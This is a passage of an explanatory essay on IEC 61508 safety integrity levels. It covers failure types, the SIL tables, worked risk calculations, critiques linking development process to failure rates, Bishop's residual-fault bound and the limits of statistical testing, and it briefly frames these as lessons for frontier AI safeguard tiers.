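# Criticisms of Safety Integrity Levels and What They Imply for Frontier AI Tiers

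## What is a safety integrity level?

A safety integrity level (SIL) is a rating, from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest), of how dependable a safety function must be. Engineers apply it to the equipment that shuts down a chemical reactor when the pressure gets too high, or that keeps two trains off the same stretch of track. The level also determines how strictly the development team must design, check and document that equipment.

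The main standard for SILs is IEC 61508, from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). According to Ladkin's *Functional Safety of Software-Based Critical Systems* (2011), it covers roughly everything except avionics and medical equipment. Developers of frontier AI models now publish similar graded tiers, which link a model's dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. Engineers have argued about SILs for long enough that their criticisms make a good test of those tiers.

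A safety function is an action that reduces a specific risk. IEC (2004), a basic guide to the standard, gives the example of a machine with a rotating blade under a hinged cover, which an operator lifts to clean the blade. The safety function is to cut power to the motor and brake the blade to a stop within one second when the cover rises by 5 mm or more. A separate requirement, SIL 2 in this example, sets how likely the function must be to work. A hazard analysis determines what the function must do to prevent injury, and a risk assessment determines how reliable it must be, given how severe the injury could be (anything from a bruise to an amputation) and how often someone lifts the cover.

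The level covers everything the function needs to work: the switch on the cover, the circuit, the motor and the brake. Only dangerous failures, meaning those that leave the hazard uncontrolled, count against the SIL. For example, if the brake stays off while the cover is open, the operator can lose a hand. The brake coming on while the cover is shut doesn't count, because it only stops production and requires a technician.

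### Random and systematic failures

In the final draft of the standard's definitions, safety integrity is the probability that a system satisfactorily performs its safety functions under all the stated conditions within a stated period (IEC, 1997). Two kinds of failure reduce that probability, and they behave so differently that engineers need different methods to deal with each.

A random failure comes from wear or physical stress in hardware. Nobody can predict when a particular relay will stick, but the average failure rate across thousands of relays is steady. Equipment with many components therefore fails at a predictable rate, and someone with good records can estimate that rate and use it in calculations.

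A systematic failure comes from a mistake in the specification, design, code or maintenance instructions. Suppose a programmer stores a reactor's temperature in a field that holds values up to 255, and the temperature reaches 256. The program fails, and every copy of it will fail whenever the temperature reaches 256. The ILO Encyclopaedia's *Electrical, Electronic and Programmable Electronic Safety-Related Control Systems* (2011) defines systematic failures by this repeatability: once a set of circumstances has produced one, the same circumstances will always produce it. Replacing the computer with an identical one won't prevent the failure from recurring, so someone has to change the design.

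IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1997) states that redundant channels of identical hardware are very effective against random failures but of little use against systematic ones. A second identical sensor gives good protection against the first wearing out, but a second copy of a program contains the same mistake as the first.

Before computers were used in safety work, engineers could mostly get by with considering only random failures. *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (Redmill, 2000) describes the usual practice. Engineers assumed, often without saying so, that a reliable system was a safe one. They took each component's failure rate from past use or an estimate and combined the rates, often using a fault tree (a diagram of how component failures combine to cause an accident). The result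 was never exact, and it left out design mistakes, an omission that was tolerable for simple equipment. But software does not wear out and all of its faults are systematic, so component failure data cannot be used to estimate its failure rate.

Brazendale (1995), in *Standards for Computer Control in the Process Sector*, recalls that computers controlled refineries for many years while relief valves, vents and electrical relays provided the protection, because people worried about how reliable the computers were. During the 1980s, computers increasingly took on the protective role too. Their advantages were that they could check their own critical parts far more often than a technician could, and could handle more sophisticated interlocks.

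The early installations were often poor, however. The ILO Encyclopaedia lists inadequate safety requirements, weak software validation, bad workmanship and documents that did not match the plant. It also cites an analysis of 34 control system incidents by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, in which 60% of the failures originated before the system entered service. Brazendale, who worked at HSE, traced most of the problems to inadequate specifications. He also warned that 34 incidents were too few for statistical significance, though studies of software faults had similar findings.

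Testing a finished system against its specification will not reveal mistakes in the specification itself. Complex software also has too many combinations of inputs to test them all, and no method of quantifying software failure had won wide acceptance. So regulators and engineers prescribed methods for specifying, designing and checking systems, hoping to prevent mistakes that later testing might miss.

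### From the HSE guidelines to IEC 61508

HSE issued a booklet, *Microprocessors in Industry*, in 1981. *Guidance on the Use of Programmable Electronic Systems* (Bell, 1986) reports that HSE then consulted extensively in August 1984 on three draft documents about "programmable electronic systems", the term then used for computer-based control and protection equipment. The finished guidelines came out in 1987.

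*SILs and Software* (Bishop, 2005) traces the idea of a safety integrity level to those guidelines. They were based on the view that programmable systems would contain design faults and that nobody could treat such faults with probabilities, so they used levels instead. Bishop notes that even then, a level both described the behaviour required of the whole safety function and served as a label for a suitable set of software development methods.

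Feedback on the guidelines showed demand for a standard that any industry could use, and work moved to the IEC, where the draft was numbered 1508. The draft gave the levels numerical failure targets, although the levels had originally been a substitute for such targets. According to Redmill, the drafters thought numbers would become more useful if testing and measurement improved. Numbers also gave different industries a common reference point for what each level meant.

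The IEC published the first edition of Part 1 in December 1998 (IEC, 1998) and the second edition of the standard, which is still in force, in April 2010. The *Standards Development* page of the 61508 Association, a membership body that takes part in the revisions, dates the third edition to early 2027.

The standard also changed what engineers aimed for. According to Ladkin, the prevailing approach in the 1990s was to find and fix everything that could go dangerously wrong with a system, which critics considered an endless task. Under IEC 61508, engineers instead estimate the risk and reduce it until it is acceptable. The SIL states how much of that reduction a given piece of equipment has to supply.

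### The two tables

A safety function can fail in two rather different situations, and the standard has a table for each.

An emergency shutdown valve may sit idle for years. If it sticks in March and nobody needs it until October, the failure does no harm before then, and none at all if a technician finds and fixes it in June. The relevant measure is therefore the chance, averaged over time, that the valve is out of action when a demand arrives. The standard calls this kind of operation low demand mode. It applies when demands come no more than once a year and no more than twice as often as the proof tests, the periodic checks that reveal hidden faults.

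When a system continuously controls something dangerous, its failure can create the danger directly, so the useful measure is instead the rate of dangerous failures per hour of running. The same measure applies to functions that face frequent demands, such as the interlock on the blade cover if an operator lifts the cover every day.

IEC (1997) sets these targets in the final draft of Part 1:

| Level | Low demand: average probability of failure on demand | High demand or continuous: probability of a dangerous failure per hour | The upper limit in plain terms |
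|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to under 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 10,000 demands, or about once in 11,000 years of running |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁴ to under 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 1,000 demands, or about once in 1,100 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻³ to under 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 100 demands, or about once in 110 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻² to under 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 10 demands, or about once in 11 years |

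Each step up lowers the permitted failure figures by a factor of ten. The hourly figures are much smaller than the per-demand figures mostly because of their units. In the 1995 draft that Brazendale described, the second column counted dangerous failures per year, and its powers of ten matched those in the first. A year has a little under 10,000 hours, which engineers round to 10⁴, so dividing the yearly figures by 10⁴ gives the hourly ones. The columns therefore agree at one demand per year. For example, a function that faces one demand a year and fails on 1 demand in 1,000 would allow an accident about once every 1,000 years.

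*Concepts and Requirements*, a set of teaching slides by Lundteigen and Rausand, gives examples of where each level is used. SIL 1 and SIL 2 are typical for functions that shut down an industrial process. SIL 3 is for the last line of protection, such as isolating an oil well or keeping a pipeline from bursting. Critical railway signalling functions often carry SIL 4.

The lower limits of the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁵ per demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour, are also the lowest failure probabilities anyone may claim for a single electronic safety system, because IEC considered them the limit of what relatively complex systems could achieve at the time. All the figures are targets. IEC accepted that engineers could check them by calculation only for random hardware failures, and would have to use qualitative methods and judgement for systematic failures.

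### The bowtie

Redmill draws the use of a SIL as a bowtie. On the left, a wide risk assessment starts with everything known about the hazard and narrows to a single result. Engineers translate that result into a SIL, a number from 1 to 4, which is the knot. On the right, the SIL fans out into a whole set of development methods. The SIL conveys very little of the months of analysis behind it.

An invented example illustrates the left half. The pressure in a chemical reactor runs dangerously high about once every five years, or 0.2 times a year. Without protection, each of these events would cause an explosion. The company and its regulator have agreed to tolerate one such explosion in 10,000 years, or 0.0001 a year. An automatic shutdown has to provide the whole reduction from 0.2 to 0.0001 explosions a year.

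For a single protection system in low demand mode, IEC gives a short formula. The average probability of failure on demand must be no more than the tolerable frequency of the accident divided by the frequency of demands:

0.0001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.0005

The shutdown may therefore fail on at most 5 demands in 10,000, since 0.2 demands a year multiplied by a failure probability of 0.0005 gives 0.0001 explosions a year. That probability lies between 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻³, so the function needs SIL 3.

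A SIL is less precise than the failure probability it is based on, because each level covers a range. A shutdown that failed on 9 demands in 10,000 would still fall within the SIL 3 band, but it would allow an explosion about every 5,600 years, more often than the target allows. A careful specification therefore includes the required failure probability, 0.0005, as well as the SIL.

Engineers have to get both the demand rate and the tolerable frequency from outside the table. They can estimate the demand rate from similar plants, from databases or by calculation. According to Brazendale, the draft standard did not let them claim that an ordinary control system would place demands on its protection less often than once in ten years, unless the control system had itself gone through the standard's process. The tolerable frequency is a social and legal decision that the standard leaves to others.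 For cases where people have no figures, IEC 61508 offers qualitative methods that assign a level using categories of severity and exposure. Other standards have their own schemes.

Multiplying 0.2 by 0.0005 is valid only if the shutdown is no more likely to be broken when the pressure rises than at any other time. Suppose the control system and the shutdown share one pressure sensor, and the sensor sticks at a low reading. The control system lets the pressure climb, and the shutdown, which gets the same reading, does nothing. A single fault has then both created the demand and disabled the protection, so the chance of failure on that demand is 1. Redmill asks for "a very strong argument" that the dangerous failures of the two systems are independent before anyone does this sort of calculation.

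Independence matters even more when several systems protect against the same hazard. If the same reactor also has a mechanical relief valve that fails on 1 demand in 100, the electronic shutdown is needed only when the valve fails. The shutdown can then fail on 5 demands in 100, since 0.01 × 0.05 is again 0.0005. Its requirement drops from SIL 3 to SIL 1, which greatly reduces the development work. But if the valve and the shutdown's sensor connect to the reactor through the same narrow pipe, and sludge blocks that pipe on 1 demand in 1,000, the blockage alone causes failures at twice the target rate.

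IEC therefore treats systems as independent only under strict conditions. The systems must use totally different approaches and different types of equipment. They must not share operating, maintenance or test procedures, or any parts or services, such as a power supply, whose failure could make them all fail dangerously. They must also be physically separate, so that a foreseeable failure in one does not affect the others. If a design breaks any of these conditions, its engineers must show by analysis that a joint failure is improbable enough compared with the target.

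### From the level to the work

On the right-hand side of the bowtie, the SIL becomes a set of instructions to the development team. According to Redmill, even SIL 1 requires a standard quality system, repeatable and documented development processes, thorough verification and validation, a record of all decisions and results, and independent assessment. He calls these basic sound engineering practices. Higher levels require all of them and add further rigour.

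For software, the standard has tables listing which techniques are "recommended" or "highly recommended" at each level. According to Ladkin, it highly recommends formal methods, which use mathematics and logic to specify and check programs, for the most critical software.

For hardware, the tables can be very concrete. An extract from the 1995 draft, which Brazendale reproduces, covers a single-channel controller that detects most of its own faults. The controller could go 48 months or more between proof tests at SIL 1, but needed one every 6 months at SIL 2. A hidden fault lasts until somebody finds it, so more frequent tests reduce the chance that the function is broken when a demand comes.

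Lundteigen and Rausand explain that a plain reliability target would be shorter than a SIL but would mainly cover hardware. Systems with a lot of software also fail because of errors in specification, programming, installation or operation, so a SIL includes rules for these as well. A function's makers can claim a level only if the function meets that level's requirements for hardware, software and systematic failures.

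Redmill describes three main purposes of a SIL. It defines the safety requirement, so a plant owner can write "SIL 3" in a contract and a supplier in another country will know roughly what the owner wants. It guides the choice of development processes. And it provides a basis for claiming that the finished system has met its safety requirement.

Because of that last purpose, the same two words have several meanings. Lundteigen and Rausand distinguish the required SIL, which comes from the risk analysis, from the claimed SIL, which the makers support with analyses, checks and tests before installation. The achieved SIL depends on failure reports from operation. The reactor above has only one real demand every five years, so most of its operating evidence would have to come from proof tests.

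## Does following a level's development rules deliver its failure rate?

Developers have to claim a SIL for a safety function before it has run for long. Software has no component data from which to calculate a failure rate, so the claim for software rests mostly on having followed the development methods for that level. But the level also specifies a failure rate, and critics of SILs argue that nobody has shown that following the methods achieves it.

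A single level, such as SIL 2, stands for both a failure rate and a list of development techniques. The critics also charge that SILs therefore conflate how likely a system is to fail with how strict its development was.

Bishop thinks the problem comes from using one label for a safety function, the equipment that performs it and the software inside that equipment. A failure rate makes sense for the function, since people can count how often a shutdown fails to happen. The plant's owner can improve that rate by running proof tests more often, without changing the code. Software, however, either contains a given fault or doesn't. How often the fault causes a failure depends on the operational profile, the mix of inputs and conditions the system meets in use. A program that mishandles one unusual sensor reading might run for decades in one plant and fail within a week in another.

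Engineers nevertheless apply the function's level to its software. Suppose a shutdown function uses two computers running different programs, either of which can stop the reactor. The function fails only if both programs fail together, so each program could be less reliable than the function. Bishop complained in 2005 that under IEC 61508, both programs still had to meet the requirements for the function's full SIL.

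The conflation also makes ordinary claims hard to interpret. Redmill asks what a supplier means by "The system is SIL 2". It could be a guarantee about the failure rate, an assumption about it, or a statement that the developers used the SIL 2 processes. He would expect the last, because it is almost always impossible to prove the rate. Yet he found people making the claim about systems whose failure rate somebody had only calculated or estimated. So besides the engineers who infer the rate from the process, there are some who claim the level from an estimated rate without following the process.

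Official definitions don't settle the matter. In IEC 61508, the levels have numerical failure targets. Electropedia's *safety integrity level* (2017), an entry in the IEC's online vocabulary, takes its definition from a railway standard. That definition describes a SIL as a number for the required degree of confidence that a system will perform its safety functions with respect to systematic failures, and includes no failure rate.

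### Arguing from the process to the product

Redmill relays a warning from two engineers, Hamilton and Rees, about a tempting but false argument. A developer reasons that because the customer required a SIL X system and the team followed the standard's process for SIL X, the team has developed a SIL X system.

The conclusion follows only if every system built with the SIL X process fails no more often than SIL X allows, which nobody has established. According to Redmill, the processes came from value judgements about what developers should do before they could reasonably claim a level. A team can follow them carefully and still miss the target failure rate, and a team that meets it usually can't prove it.

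Hamilton and Rees traced the mistake to forgetting that safety engineers must both build a safe system and collect evidence that it is as safe as it needs to be. In the corrected argument, the customer required a SIL X system, so good practice called for the SIL X process. Following the process generated the appropriate evidence, and assessors found from that evidence that the team had kept to the process. This version is valid, but its conclusion is only about what the team did. Redmill adds that the evidence is usually too weak to show that the system meets its SIL, though it increases confidence in the software.

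Even the corrected argument needs an assessor who can tell strong evidence from weak. Lindsay and McDermid, whose 1997 work Redmill also cites, complained that SIL methods offered little guidance on this. They wanted criteria, tied to the integrity requirement, for judging how thoroughly the team had followed the process and checked the product. In a hypothetical reactor project, an assessor who checked only that a shutdown test plan existed would pass a completed, signed plan that omitted the case where the pressure sensor sticks.

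The same complaint applies well beyond SILs. In *A Strategy for Improving Safety Related Software Engineering Standards*, Fenton and Neil (1998) looked at a field of more than 250 software engineering standards, using the draft of IEC 61508 as their main example. They found no evidence that any existing standard was effective, meaning that using it properly improved the software at a reasonable cost. They were more worried that the way the standards were written made it impossible to tell whether they were effective. IEC 61508 was not yet widely used, so this lack of evidence doesn't show that its methods fail.

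Fenton and Neil also explain why, in some industries, a process can be good evidence of a product's quality. A car factory makes the same product over and over. If its process has turned out thousands of sound gearboxes, the next one is probably sound too, and inspecting each gearbox adds little. Most software systems are new designs. Even if their developers repeat the process exactly, they apply it to a different problem each time, so earlier successes are weaker evidence about the next product.

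Habli, Hawkins and Kelly (2010), in *Software safety*, describe a large "inductive gap" between the failure rate a function needs and the evidence that its developers followed a good process. They distinguish the aleatoric uncertainty described by a failure rate, which is chance in the world, such as how often a relay sticks, from the epistemic uncertainty that process evidence reduces, which is the limits of what people know about the system. Anyone who uses a well-documented process to support a required failure rate therefore needs to justify why the confidence it provides is enough for that rate.

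Habli and colleagues accept that a rigorous process gives people good reason to trust its outputs, such as test results and mathematical proofs. But developers usually leave out an argument connecting those outputs to the particular safety function. For instance, a trustworthy proof that a program never divides by zero is little help in judging whether the program will close the right valve.

### How many faults can a level allow?

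IEC 61508 recommends techniques for each level, which implies that software developed with them will meet the level's failure rate. Bishop finds no technical basis for this link. At best it could hold on average, and any particular project might do much worse. He considers it an abuse of the standard to claim a failure rate just because the developers used the recommended techniques.

Development methods affect how many faults a program contains, whereas a SIL limits how often the system fails. A technical basis would have to connect the two, and Bishop had already worked on that connection with a colleague. Bishop and Bloomfield (2002), in *Worst Case Reliability Prediction Based on a Prior Estimate of Residual Defects*, begin with a single fault. Suppose it causes λ failures per hour, and the developers test the program for T hours under realistic conditions. The chance that the fault stays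 hidden for the whole test is e^(−λT), where e is the constant 2.718. If the fault does cause a failure, the developers fix it and it does no more harm. Its expected contribution to the failure rate after the test is therefore:

λ × e^(−λT)

The faults that add most to the expected failure rate after testing are those that cause a failure about once per test length. Testing usually catches faults that cause more frequent failures, and faults that cause much rarer ones do little harm if they survive. In a 1,000-hour test, a fault that causes a failure every 100 hours has only about 1 chance in 22,000 of going undetected. A fault that causes one every 100,000 hours has a 99% chance of going undetected, but adds only about 0.00001 failures per hour. A fault that causes one about every 1,000 hours has a 37% chance of going undetected, so it adds an expected 0.00037 failures per hour.

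A fault's contribution is largest when its derivative with respect to λ, (1 − λT) × e^(−λT), is zero, which happens at λ = 1/T. The contribution is then 1/(eT). No single fault can add more than this to the expected failure rate, however often it causes failures, so N faults can add at most N/(eT).

Developers don't always manage to fix a fault the first time it causes a failure. If they need to see d failures first, Bishop and Bloomfield treat the fault as d times slower to find, which has the same effect as shortening the test to T/d. The full bound is:

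failure rate ≤ Nd/(eT)

Here N is the number of faults in the program when testing starts, d is the number of failures each fault causes before the developers fix it, T is the hours of testing, and e is 2.718.

The bound is useful because it can be calculated without knowing how often each fault causes failures. It does require an estimate of N. It also assumes that the operational profile is the same during and after testing, that fixing one fault doesn't change how the others behave, that each failure comes from only one fault, so the rates add up, and that the developers notice every failure. The result is also an average. A program that starts with a single worst-case fault ends up with a failure rate of 1/T if the fault remains and zero if it has been removed.

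A SIL limits only dangerous failures, so Bishop applies the bound to dangerous faults alone. If λ_SIL is the highest dangerous failure rate a level permits, the bound stays within the level when:

N ≤ e × λ_SIL × T ÷ d

He assumes 10,000 hours of testing, a little over a year, and developers who fix each fault after its first failure, so that d = 1. For SIL 1 this gives 2.718 × 0.00001 × 10,000, or about 0.27 dangerous faults. The other levels follow in the same way:

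| Level | Highest permitted rate of dangerous failures | Most dangerous faults allowed, on average | Chance that the program has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 0.27 | 73% |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 0.027 | 97.3% |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 0.0027 | 99.7% |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 0.00027 | 99.97% |

The figure of 0.27 dangerous faults per program means that if 100 teams each wrote a program to this standard, about 27 of the programs would contain a dangerous fault. Even SIL 1, the lowest level, requires a better-than-even chance that the developers have removed every dangerous fault.

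These limits may be stricter than necessary because they assume the worst case. A program with more faults could still meet its target if those faults rarely cause failures. Bishop reports empirical arguments that actual failure rates are at most about ten times lower than the bound, which would relax each limit by at most one row of the table.

On this model, each step up in SIL requires developers to leave ten times fewer dangerous faults, so SIL 4 requires a thousand times fewer than SIL 1. Bishop thinks this partly justifies the standard's extra rigour, but notes that it is hard to know how much of the reduction the extra techniques achieve.

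### A SIL 1 project

Bishop then applies the bound to anonymised data from a real safety-related system developed under a SIL 1 process. He describes the data as fairly typical of SIL 1 developments. The program had 200,000 lines of new code. The developers found 800 faults, or 4 per thousand lines, and 25 of them were dangerous.

Bishop estimated from the rate of new fault discoveries that 20 to 40 faults remained when final testing began, 1 or 2 of them dangerous. Final testing lasted 1,060 hours. The bound therefore gives an average time between dangerous failures of at least about 2,880 hours (2.718 × 1,060) if there was one dangerous fault, or about 1,440 hours if there were two.

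SIL 1 requires more than 100,000 hours between dangerous failures. The predicted time for software developed under a SIL 1 process was 35 to 70 times too short. Even if the true time were ten times the predicted bound, it would be at most 29,000 hours. The system was still acceptable for its purpose because other protections prevented most of the software's dangerous failures from causing harm.

The equipment then ran for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure. Seven harmless faults appeared, about one every 430 hours. That was better than the bound's worst case of one failure of any kind every 72 to 144 hours on average. Bishop concludes that the bound is conservative, provided the estimate of remaining faults is right.

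The absence of dangerous failures in 3,000 hours is much weaker evidence. If the software had a dangerous failure every 2,880 hours on average, it would have about a 35% chance of running that long without one. At one every 1,440 hours, the chance would be about 12%. So the record doesn't refute the prediction, and it falls far short of demonstrating SIL 1. Bishop also tries a more generous calculation, which he calls unjustifiable. He assumes that 3% of failures are dangerous, because about 3% of the faults found in development were. This gives 14,000 hours between dangerous failures, which still misses SIL 1 by a factor of seven.

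This was one project, and its result depends on an estimate of faults not yet found. But the team followed the level's process, and the best available calculation did not support the level's failure rate.

Program size was a large part of the problem. Developers who use the same methods tend to leave about the same number of faults per thousand lines. Bishop cites 3 per thousand as achievable with good commercial practice, which would leave 3,000 in a program of a million lines. A failure rate applies to the whole program, whatever its length. Two teams could therefore use identical SIL 2 techniques with equal care and produce software with very different failure rates because one program is much longer.

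For comparison, Bishop imagines the same SIL 1 process applied to a program of 10,000 lines. Its developers would find about 40 faults, one of them dangerous, and leave about 0.05 dangerous faults behind. He concludes that this smaller program would meet SIL 1, because 0.05 is well under the table's limit of 0.27. That conclusion depends on the table's 10,000 hours of testing. After only 1,060 hours, as in the real project, the limit would be 0.029, and the smaller program would also exceed it.

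Better code would help, but developers of large programs have little room for improvement. McDermid and Kelly (2006), as quoted in a presentation by the safety consultancy Adelard, report a general view that 1 fault per thousand lines is world class and that fewer than 0.1 is exceptional. Bishop's project had 20 to 40 faults left in 200,000 lines, or 0.1 to 0.2 per thousand. If the two fault counts are roughly comparable, the project was already close to exceptional.

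### Avionics code at two levels

Bishop's calculation concerns a single level. Comparing levels would show more directly whether stricter rules leave fewer faults, and the best-known comparison comes from aircraft. *Air vehicle Software Static Code Analysis Lessons Learnt* (German and Mooney, 2001) describes the British Ministry of Defence's use of static analysis on military avionics. In static analysis, people and software tools examine code without running it. The programs ranged from 3,000 to 300,000 lines and controlled such things as engines, fuel, cockpit warnings and anti-skid brakes.

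The developers of the analysed software had followed DO-178B, the standard for avionics software. It grades software by how bad the consequences of a failure would be. Level A is for software whose failure could contribute to a catastrophe, and level B is just below it. Habli and colleagues explain that the level determines how many objectives the developers must meet and how independent their checks must be. The analysts found no significant difference between levels A and B in the rate of anomalies (mistakes or suspicious features in the code).

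The differences between programming languages were much larger. A version of the study from 2003 gives these averages:

| Language | Lines of code per anomaly | Anomalies per thousand lines |
|---|---|---|
| C | 6 to 38 | 26 to 167 |
| Pascal | 20 | 50 |
| Ada | 40 | 25 |
| PL/M | 50 | 20 |
| Lucol | 80 | 12.5 |
| SPARK | 250 | 4 |

SPARK is a restricted version of Ada designed to let tools analyse programs thoroughly. Part of its advantage may come from how the analysts measured quality, since SPARK developers can use similar tools to remove many such anomalies before anyone else looks at the code.

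About 1% of the anomalies had implications for safety. *Issues in Safety Assurance* (Thomas, 2003) lists examples, including software that failed to send warnings, displayed misleading data, or failed to operate switches when required. Thomas concludes from the study that the practices for higher levels did not affect defect rates, and more generally that process correlates little with safety.

That goes further than the study can support. Levels A and B are adjacent and have similar requirements. One important difference is that level A developers must test more exhaustively, to show that each condition in the code can change the outcome of a decision. Static analysis finds many mistakes that even very thorough testing misses, so it's not too surprising that code with the extra testing had about as many of these anomalies as code without it. The result can't show whether level A code is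 better than code at the lowest levels, or better than code whose developers followed no standard.

The analysts also did not measure failure rates, and an anomaly may rarely cause a failure if it is in a part of the program that hardly ever runs. Only 1 anomaly in 100 affected safety, so level A could have had a tenth as many dangerous anomalies as level B while the total fell by less than 1%. The programs differed in purpose, size and language, and any of these differences could hide an effect of the level or make one appear where there is none.

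In a passage that Habli and colleagues quote, DO-178B states that a software level does not imply a failure rate, and that safety engineers cannot use levels as they use hardware failure rates. IEC 61508, by contrast, sets a numerical target for every level. The study is therefore a more serious problem for users of SILs, who need to assume that stricter methods lead to fewer dangerous failures, than for DO-178B.

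McDermid reached a more cautious version of Thomas's conclusion. In a 2001 passage that Habli and colleagues quote, he wrote that the evidence did not support the assumption that processes for higher levels produce software with lower failure rates. He acknowledged that his assessment was not conclusive, but called the assumption at least questionable.

Thomas, who wants engineers to abandon SILs, also questions why the methods should depend on the level. Reserving the strongest methods for SIL 3 and SIL 4 makes sense only if they cost too much to use elsewhere. He points to several projects that greatly reduced defects and saved money, because avoiding a mistake is cheaper than finding and fixing it later. If those projects are typical, developers should use the strongest methods at every level.

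### Systematic capability

Defenders of IEC 61508 can reply that it doesn't treat the development methods as proof of a failure rate. Ladkin (2018) explains in *Collected stopgap measures* that SILs are quantitative for random hardware failures but not for software. For systematic failures, the standard has a separate grade, systematic capability, which runs from SC 1 to SC 4. The standard defines it as a measure of confidence that an element (a part of a safety system, such as a sensor or a program) meets the requirements for systematic safety integrity (quoted by the training firm Silmetric, 2014).

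In a 2020 mailing-list message quoted in Olwen (2020), Ladkin describes systematic capability (SC) more plainly as a non-numerical grade of how suitable something is for a safety function with a given SIL. Engineers can use an SC 3 program in a SIL 3 function, but not an SC 2 program. Developers can claim a higher grade if they used more of the listed techniques. According to Ladkin, the standard deliberately leaves out probabilities of systematic failure.

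Guidance for users also rejects the false argument that Hamilton and Rees described. *Is it necessary to choose techniques and measures from those recommended*, a help page from the industrial controls maker Omron, explains that the tables of software techniques are not checklists that guarantee integrity. No algorithm for combining the techniques can guarantee success, because too many factors affect software.

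This is a fair reply to the charge that the standard claims too much, but it doesn't fill the gap that Habli and colleagues describe. Engineers responsible for a SIL 3 function still need it, including its software, to fail less than once in ten million hours. SC 3 means that they may use a program in that function, but it doesn't include an estimate of how often the program will fail. Because SIL 3 and SC 3 share a number, this difference is also easy to forget.

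Ladkin defends the basic idea with an example. One team writes its program carefully in SPARK and uses a validated translator and a verified compiler to turn it into machine code. For a second program, a customer sends the specification to "some random C shop" and accepts whatever comes back. Anyone would have more reason to rely on the first program, even without a failure rate for either. The language figures in German and Mooney's study also suggest that how people write software matters a lot, even if moving from level B to level A made no visible difference.

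He is more sceptical about how the standard applies the idea, which he calls "check-boxy". Developers have to say whether they used formal methods, but not how, why or on what. Lindsay and McDermid had raised much the same problem 23 years earlier. Ladkin also counts almost 60 documents that a developer has to produce under the 2010 software part, about a third of them on testing. Olwen, who has long experience of companies that write in C, is harsher, and complains of a box-ticking attitude that ignores whether a technique suits the job.

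The third edition deals with part of this. IEC lists a clearer distinction between the required SIL and the achieved systematic capability among the main changes to Part 1, presumably because users weren't drawing that distinction reliably. IEC has also extended the requirements for reaching SC 3 and SC 4 in the software part.

An assessor can also use evidence of rigour in a calculation without assuming that a technique has a failure rate. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, agree with the critics that there is no scientific basis for deriving a SIL's failure rate from a set of precautions. But they point out that the precautions are meant to prevent faults altogether, and that this sometimes works with simple products. Software with no dangerous faults will not fail dangerously however long it runs. Evidence about the development process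 could therefore support a probability that a program has no dangerous faults.

Suppose a protection system will face 10,000 demands in its lifetime, and its owner wants to be 90% sure that the software will never cause an accident. The owner could show either that the software fails on no more than about 1 demand in 100,000, or that there is a 90% chance it contains no dangerous faults. The second claim has the advantage of not depending on the operational profile, so it stays true in another plant where some demands are more common, as long as the range of possible demands and the correct responses are the same.

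Operation without failure strengthens a claim like this. Strigini and Povyakalo consider a safety system in a car model that has only a 50% chance of being free of faults. If the fleet goes a year without that system failing, the chance of a second such year with the same number of cars is more than 80%, even under the most pessimistic assumption about how often a faulty version would fail.

Somebody still has to justify the 50%. The developers could point to earlier products from the same process that never failed. But those products may have had faults that years of use and inspection didn't reveal, and the new product may differ from them in some way that matters.

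## Can the failure rates attached to the levels be verified?

Engineers could run a system and count its dangerous failures instead of inferring its failure rate from how its developers worked. Unlike Bishop's bound, this method doesn't require an estimate of how many faults remain in the code. But the lower the rate they want to show, the longer the system has to run, and for most levels nobody could run it for long enough.

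Suppose a system fails dangerously at a constant rate of r times per hour. Its chance of running for T hours without such a failure is e^(−rT). To claim that the true rate is below r, engineers need a failure-free run so long that a system with rate r would be unlikely to manage it. For 99% confidence, its chance of managing it must be no more than 1%. For a confidence of C:

e^(−rT) = 1 − C

Taking the natural logarithm (ln) of both sides and rearranging gives the length of the test:

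T = −ln(1 − C) ÷ r

At 99% confidence, −ln(0.01) is about 4.6, so the test must last 4.6 times as long as the average time between failures that the engineers want to claim. The table uses the highest rate each level permits in continuous operation, which is the easiest to show:

| Claim | Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours at 99% confidence | Time for one copy running nonstop |
|---|---|---|---|
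| Under 1 failure in 10,000 hours | 10⁻⁴ per hour | 46,000 | 5 years |
| SIL 1 | 10⁻⁵ per hour | 460,000 | 53 years |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻⁶ per hour | 4.6 million | 530 years |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻⁷ per hour | 46 million | 5,300 years |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁸ per hour | 460 million | 53,000 years |

Accepting 95% confidence cuts these times by only about a third. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reprints a similar table from an annex of IEC 61508. The table requires 4.6 billion hours at SIL 4, ten times as many, because it uses the strictest rate in the band.

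Thomas thinks that even a very large amount of testing is unlikely to show a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 hours at 99% confidence, and SIL 1 requires a rate ten times lower. Testing many copies at once helps, provided they meet different conditions. With 100 copies, demonstrating SIL 1 would take about six months, but demonstrating SIL 4 would take more than five years even with 10,000 copies.

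Functions that act only on demand are much easier to test. If a shutdown fails on a fraction p of demands, its chance of handling n demands without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 99% confident that the fraction is no higher than p, engineers therefore need about 4.6/p demands in a row without a failure. The least strict limit for SIL 4 is 1 failure in 10,000 demands, which requires about 46,000 demands. If a simulator can produce a realistic demand every minute, the test takes 32 days. Verifying SIL 4 can therefore take about a month for a function that acts on demand and 53,000 years for one that runs constantly. Thomas asks why a rarely used function and a constantly running one should share a level.

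### What the test assumes

These times assume that the failure rate is constant, that the test reproduces the operational profile, and that nobody changes the system.

A failure rate can change even if the software doesn't. A program that slowly fills its memory is more likely to fail in its tenth week than in its first, so a thousand one-week tests would miss the problem.

The operational profile matters because the same program can fail often in one plant and hardly ever in another. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, knew of no way to convert a failure rate measured in one environment into a rate for another.

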